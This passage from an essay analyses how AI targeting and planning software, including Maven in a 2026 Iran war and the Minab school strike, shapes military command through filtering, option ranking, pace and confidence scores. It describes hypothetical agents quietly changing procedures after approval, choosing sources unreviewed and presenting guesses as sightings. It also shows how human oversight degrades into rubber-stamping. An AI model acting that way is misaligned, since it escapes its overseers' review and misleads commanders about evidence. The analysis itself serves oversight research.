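However, the word "indirectly" needs a limit. Otherwise, the army might be said to have indirectly devised the captain's mule plan because it trained the captain, who would then get no credit. Pigeau and McCann could answer that credit belongs to the last person in the chain. The captain would then get credit for the mule plan, and an engineer would get credit for a route that software planned three years later in a valley the engineer had never heard of. This answer preserves the definition only by assuming that software can never deserve credit.

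A more natural reading is that command devises a learned rule by testing it and deciding to use it. An officer who sees that the program trades one ambush for six hours and accepts this has made the rule part of the force's control. The officer does not need to know how the training worked, just as a commander can adopt a drill somebody else wrote.

This reading fails when the software changes after the officer has approved it. Richard and colleagues note that an agent that keeps memories changes from week to week, even if nobody has declared a change, and that agents can gain access to tools that were not in the certified version. Suppose that by the sixth week the captain's agent has stopped asking one village for road reports because its earlier reports were late. Nobody agreed to this procedure. In the Canadian model it cannot be command, because no human created it, and it does not seem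 to be control either, because command did not devise it. It would be another circumstance the captain has to deal with, like the landslide.

An officer could bring the procedure back under control by finding it and deciding whether to keep it. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend that test evidence about an agent have an expiry date and that the decision to use the agent be a continuing one. In the Canadian model, a commander would have to keep renewing the decision to adopt the software, and any change would remain outside control until someone reviewed it.

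### Who sets the initial conditions

Pigeau and McCann also wrote that algorithms "do not set their own initial conditions". This is still true at the start of training, when people choose the data, the goal and the method for setting the first values of a and b. It is less true once agents are at work, because algorithms then set the initial conditions for many later steps. When a planning agent gives a job to another agent, it writes the second agent's instructions and chooses what information to pass on. An agent with a memory also leaves notes that affect where it starts the next day.

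Tracing everything back to the first step would not distinguish machines from people. Alberts and Hayes observe that earlier, longer-term decisions set the conditions for command, including how much training and trust a force already has. The captain can command without having chosen the army's trucks, the colonel's order or their own upbringing, so an algorithm's inability to choose its first conditions does not show that it cannot command. The remark is more useful as a reminder to find out who chose those conditions.

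### The vendor's engineers

Engineers at Palantir, Lumbra and the companies that train the underlying AI models helped devise much of the software in Agent Network. If devising control is always an act of command, then either these engineers were commanding or the software is not control. Pigeau and McCann would probably have to accept that the engineers were commanding, because in their model any human can command, and creating new processes comes first in their table of commanding acts.

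Commanding means expressing will to accomplish the mission. An engineer who works with a headquarters and rewrites its routing software the night after a landslide knows the mission, and is commanding by any reasonable reading of that definition. An engineer who trains a general planning model may have no mission in mind beyond a product deadline, and may not know that an army will use the model. That engineer has contributed to control, as a truck designer does, but unlike the truck designer has also made choices about how to weigh hours of delay against the risk of an ambush.

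The CAR model does not describe either engineer well, because its concept of authority leaves out the influence of someone whose decisions are built into other people's tools. Neither engineer has legal authority over soldiers, and their contracts may make them answerable only to their employer. With little authority and little responsibility, they fall into minimal balanced command, alongside the raw recruit. But a recruit's mistake usually affects one checkpoint, while a badly chosen training goal could affect every convoy that uses the software.

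Pigeau and McCann could count this influence as authority. An engineer who had it without accepting responsibility for the mission would then be in the dangerous quadrant. An army would therefore have good reason to explain its purposes to the engineer and to require an officer to approve the choices that affect lives. Lumbra may need less explanation than most companies, since the department describes its leaders as veterans of combat and intelligence work.

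Military staff are also starting to do engineering work. An intelligence security official told Defense One that many Defense Department offices were starting to use agents, and was enthusiastic about letting people build their own. Under the 2002 table, an analyst who builds an agent is commanding, because the analyst has created a new control process, even if no superior knows the agent exists. The official acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

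## How machine-run control shapes what commanders decide

In the Canadian model, people devise, start, change and stop control. Control also influences commanders, because they depend on it to learn what is happening and what they could do about it. Machine-run control can affect a decision at four points before the commander makes it.

| Step | What enters | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
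| Reporting | Sensor data, messages and records | A picture of the situation | The software never consults a source, and the map shows no gap |
| Selecting options | That picture, and criteria for ranking plans | A short list of plans | The list omits the plan the commander would have preferred |
| Setting the pace | Recommendations that need approval | Seconds or minutes for each decision | Recommendations arrive faster than anyone can check them |
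| Showing confidence | Scores, old observations and guesses | A number, colour or label | A doubtful item looks certain |

Staff officers have always shaped commanders' decisions, as software now can, by choosing which reports a general should read and how many plans to present. An anxious staff can also make a guess sound like a fact. But software can discard far more reports and plans than a staff does, and a general can't ask it privately for a candid opinion afterwards, as they could with a staff officer.

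### Reports and options

Some filtering is unavoidable. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

In *Command and Control in the 21st Century*, a Canadian Forces College paper, Forget (2007) concluded that networks had already given people more information than they could absorb. Forget quotes van Creveld, who thought that an organization with too little information for a task could either process more of it or redesign the task to need less. Filtering software is the first remedy, and mission command is close to the second, since a colonel who lets the captain choose the method doesn't need to know about every bridge.

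Suppose the captain's headquarters receives 1,000 reports on the day of the landslide and software passes on 50 of them. Five of the 1,000 mention mules for hire. If the software chose at random, the chance that none of those five got through would be about

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A good filter does much better than chance on subjects its designers expected to matter, such as roadside bombs. But the designers of a filter for truck convoys probably don't think about mules, so the filter might do no better than chance on that subject.

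An AI agent can also choose which sources to consult. Richard and colleagues argue that this gives it decision rights, meaning a share of the authority to decide, because its choice of sources determines what information the commander can reason with. A headquarters can transfer these rights to the agent without anyone deciding to do so.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the point with an imagined naval task group. An agent maintains the group's shared map, looks for gaps in it, and queries whichever radar, aircraft or sonar seems most likely to fill them. If the agent misses a gap, nobody sends a sensor to look, and the map appears complete. They acknowledge that they mostly inferred such problems from how agents work, without testing them.

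The second step concerns plans. Suppose there are twelve feasible ways to get the aid past the landslide, and the captain would choose the mules after seeing all twelve. The software ranks the plans and shows the top three. If its ranking is unrelated to the captain's own criteria, the chance that the mule plan appears is

3 ÷ 12 = ¼

The captain would still usually see a decent plan. At least one of the captain's three favourites would appear about 62 per cent of the time. The best plan on the screen would rank about third of the twelve on average, but nothing on the screen would show that a better one existed.

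The software's ranking can also work against the captain's priorities, which is worse than being unrelated to them. If the software favours speed, the captain cares most about not losing trucks, and the fastest roads are the most dangerous, the captain may never see the mule plan. The three plans might also be nearly identical, such as convoys on the same track at different hours, which would leave the captain choosing only a departure time.

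Failures in reporting make this worse. If the software consults the register of mule owners 80 per cent of the time, the mule plan appears on the screen only 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent of the time.

In another illustration, Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give a planning agent the same problem and get different options, because small variations early in its work affect everything that follows. These differences make the agent harder to test, but they could help the captain. If each run produced an independent list of three options, running the software twice would raise the chance of seeing the mule plan from 25 to 44 per cent.

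A fair comparison must also consider what people would have done without the software. A tired staff might think of only four of the twelve plans and present them all, so the mule plan would have a one-in-three chance of being among them. Software that ranked the plans even moderately well would do better. But staff members have the advantage of talking to one another and to the captain. In a third illustration, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering, and a coordinating agent combines the results. Each plan is sound, but the plans are based on different positions for the same forces. Richard and colleagues point out that staff officers used to catch such conflicts when they coordinated the plans themselves.

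### Time and confidence

Suppose the software goes on to manage every convoy in the district and sends a duty officer sixty recommendations an hour. The officer has

3,600 seconds ÷ 60 = 60 seconds

for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the officer can check 20 recommendations an hour and has to delay the other 40 or approve them unread. If one recommendation in 50 is seriously wrong and the officer approves the 40, about ten bad ones will go out unchecked in a twelve-hour shift.

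Three officers could check every recommendation only while the rate stays at sixty an hour. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that reassigns military units whenever their condition changes, so the officer's workload depends on how many recommendations the software produces. The officer then has the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, cites reporting from Gaza that some targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds and that, in practice, the person making them only confirmed that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 recommendations an hour.

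A high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is checking the recommendations. Suppose two headquarters each approve 59 of 60 recommendations. In one, the software made a single mistake and the officer caught it. In the other, it made six and the officer caught one. Richard and colleagues note that approvals become more common both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit. Once people approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. During exercises, a headquarters could also test officers with recommendations it knows are wrong.

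Confidence can mislead even an officer who has plenty of time. Suppose the software marks a bridge as safe for trucks with 95 per cent confidence. That number may mean only that it read the bridge's record correctly. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a flood has damaged the bridge since someone wrote the record, the chance that the bridge is really safe is

0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67

The officer sees a score of 95 per cent and sends the convoy, but might have sent someone to look first if the score had been 67 per cent. Showing the date of the record beside the score would help and would take very little effort.

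An agent with a memory makes the age and origin of evidence harder to trace. In the naval illustration, the agent maintains the map from one watch to the next and passes its earlier inferences to the new officer along with actual observations, without marking which is which. An officer on Wednesday could therefore mistake a guess the agent made on Monday for a sighting.

### How readily people go along

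All this matters more because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily, especially under time pressure, a tendency called automation bias. Richard and colleagues summarize several decades of research on how people supervise machines, giving the direction of most effects but not their size.

More automation generally improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it also leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails. In the cited research, people who only monitor a system notice failures later, take in information more passively, and need time to work out what is going on before they can step in. They also pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable. Studies of people who supervise several vehicles or other objects remotely suggest that the time available predicts how well they take over control, often better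 than experience does.

Showing operators how a system reached its answer is an imperfect remedy. It tends to improve their awareness and performance, but the results vary between tasks, and some displays add to their mental load. An explanation can even increase over-reliance by making a bad answer sound more plausible. Newer research on people who supervise software and web agents suggests that they check selectively because they can't follow everything an agent does while it works.

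Richard and colleagues caution that findings from other fields have not been tested in command and control. Officers may be more sceptical than drivers or office workers, since they expect an enemy to deceive them. They may also be more deferential, since they work in a hierarchy and must often act before they are certain. Players in Clark and colleagues' wargames mostly accepted the forces and tactics offered to them, which is slight evidence for deference.

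A Project Ploughshares article quotes researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who say that people find it hard to choose other paths once a system has offered one option or a few. The article uses the term "cognitive compression" for the cumulative result, in which a person remains nominally in charge but works within limits that a machine has increasingly set. It also cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on a bias towards action, in which people act even when waiting would be better. A short list of options could strengthen this bias if every plan on it called for action.

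These descriptions are plausible, but they don't establish how often a display changes a commander's choice. Researchers could measure this by asking officers to weight speed, safety and secrecy before they see any plans. Those weights would identify each officer's best plan among the twelve. One group would then see all twelve plans, and another would see three chosen without regard to the weights, with a button to ask for more. A third group would sketch its own plans before seeing the three. If the second group rarely pressed the button, the short list would be limiting its choices. If the third group pressed it more often, armies could reduce that effect by having officers sketch their own plans first.

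### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The United States has already used software that does much of this work in a war. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, is the American military's main software for intelligence and targeting. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite video for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes, and people check the labels. The system can then rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike by factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target.

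*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials told the press the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. The system therefore affected what commanders saw and which options they considered.

It also affected the pace. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, and forces using Maven struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because many people worked at the same time and planners had selected many of the targets well before the war.

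In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making judgment worse. This could be true if analysts used the hours they saved to think harder about each target, but a headquarters can also use those hours to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check whether a target was a legitimate military one. If so, someone in command chose to strike that fast, and the software didn't force them to.

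### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly.

The building stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the compound, and that it had a playground. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders.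 Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

Press accounts largely agree on this much. They disagree about what part AI played.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials thought the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound would have come from a target list people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. They said AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets.

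Accounts from September, drawing on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, give AI a larger part. Chennamkulath reports that officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg about outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists stale satellite imagery among the contributing causes.

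In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. These claims are compatible with each other and with the March accounts, because software could have recommended a site from a list people had made, and a person could then have approved it.

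The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains open. The clearest failure is the missing note, which occurred in the reporting step and could have happened without AI. One of the databases involved dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Much less is known about the later steps, including whether anyone began the optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that the images were seven years old, so it would also help to know whether the screen gave any sign of their age.

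Better software might have saved the school. Albergotti's sources thought an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school, and some targeting experts want automatic checks against public maps. Control can therefore improve a commander's decisions as well as distort them. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that help prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

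Speed may also have affected how leaders judged the war. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. This is one expert's interpretation, and American generals ran short of targets in Korea long before AI. Still, a system that counts strikes every hour gives commanders a visible measure of success, even though the count doesn't show whether the enemy is closer to giving in.

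### What the model already covers

The 2002 article covers more of how control shapes command than its one-way definitions suggest. Pigeau and McCann describe control as providing "the means and context for command". A display that offers a commander three plans is an ordinary example of control restricting flexibility. Too much control can also stifle command, as it threatened to do when senior officers flew over Vietnam in helicopters.

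*Command as Creative Human Will* says that command should overcome the limits control places on flexibility. A captain ordered to use trucks can do this, because the captain knows about the order and can ask the colonel to change it. But a captain who sees three truck plans may not know that the software evaluated nine others, and so may not know to ask for them.

The same difficulty affects the model's account of will, which includes reaching one's own decision and requires motivation and opportunity. The captain looking at three truck plans has the motivation, because they want to deliver the aid, and the opportunity, because they have the money and permission to hire mules. They compare the plans carefully and choose one despite opposition from the staff. By the model's standards this looks like command, although the software had already settled the most important question by offering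 only truck plans.

The captain still has a will, even when machines filter the reports. An enemy who builds dummy tanks also selects what a general sees, but the deceived general is still commanding. People always decide from a partial view. As perceptual control theory implies, the captain can act only on the road as it appears in the reports.

The enemy built the dummy tanks to mislead the general, whereas the captain's own side built the display to help. This difference matters to the model because, under the 2002 definition, control should enable command. A display that regularly hides the captain's best option is therefore bad control. The model gives grounds for criticizing such a display once someone has discovered the problem, but no way to discover it.

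The CAR model doesn't reveal the problem either. Forget used it to argue that networks weaken commanders, because superiors with instant access to information can take decisions away from them. A commander who lost decisions this way would be pushed towards ineffectual command and would certainly notice. With the three plans, nobody has taken a decision away from the captain, who has the same rank, budget and legal power as before. An observer would therefore give the same score for authority whether the screen showed three plans or twelve.

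### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to recognize that command and control affect each other. Command devises control, and control supplies much of what command works with. The circularity that Pigeau and McCann found in NATO's glossary was in its definitions, and two things that affect each other can still be defined separately, as a heater and a thermostat can. The 2002 definitions could therefore stay as they are, with an added statement that each affects the other.

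The model's rule that control should remain subordinate to command could also stay, because a general who relies on staff advice isn't subordinate to the staff. But this revision is weak because it only describes control's influence on command, and an officer who accepts it still doesn't know what to do in practice.

A more practical fix is to treat designing the display as an act of command. This follows fairly easily from the 2002 table, which lists creating a process and setting the conditions for action as command. Whoever decides that the software should show three plans, ranked by speed, makes a choice that affects every later mission. A force could require a commander to approve that choice, along with the sources the software consults, the meaning of its confidence scores and the number of recommendations it may send in an hour. If an officer needs three minutes to check a recommendation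 properly, the limit would be 20 an hour for each officer on duty.

In the example, if the captain set the ranking criteria and the software followed them perfectly, the chance of seeing the best plan would rise from one in four to certainty. Real captains would gain less because they leave many of their criteria unstated and may discover what they care about only when they see a plan they dislike. An agent that chooses new sources during a mission also rebuilds part of the display each day, after the commander has approved the design.

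Approval could become a formality here as well. A captain who clicks through the default settings has not commanded in any useful sense. A junior officer may have no power to change those settings, in which case someone at a higher level would have to answer for them, and investigators would at least be able to question that person.

A third repair would change the account of will so that, besides motivation and opportunity, commanders need a way to learn about the situation that doesn't pass through the same filter. Pigeau and McCann could reasonably reply that opportunity already means favourable circumstances, including a clear view of the situation. But naming the requirement separately would make it harder to overlook, since a headquarters might have money, permission and eager officers while getting all its information through one piece of software.

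For the captain, an independent view might mean telephoning the village or walking up to the slide. For a headquarters with thousands of reports, it could mean having an officer read a random sample of what the software discarded. The display could also reserve one place for a plan drawn at random from the nine it would otherwise leave out. If the ranking always hid the captain's favourite, that place would reveal it only one time in nine. But over ten similar missions the chance of seeing it at least once would be

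1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

and a captain who has once seen a much better plan in the random place has good reason to ask how the software ranks the others.
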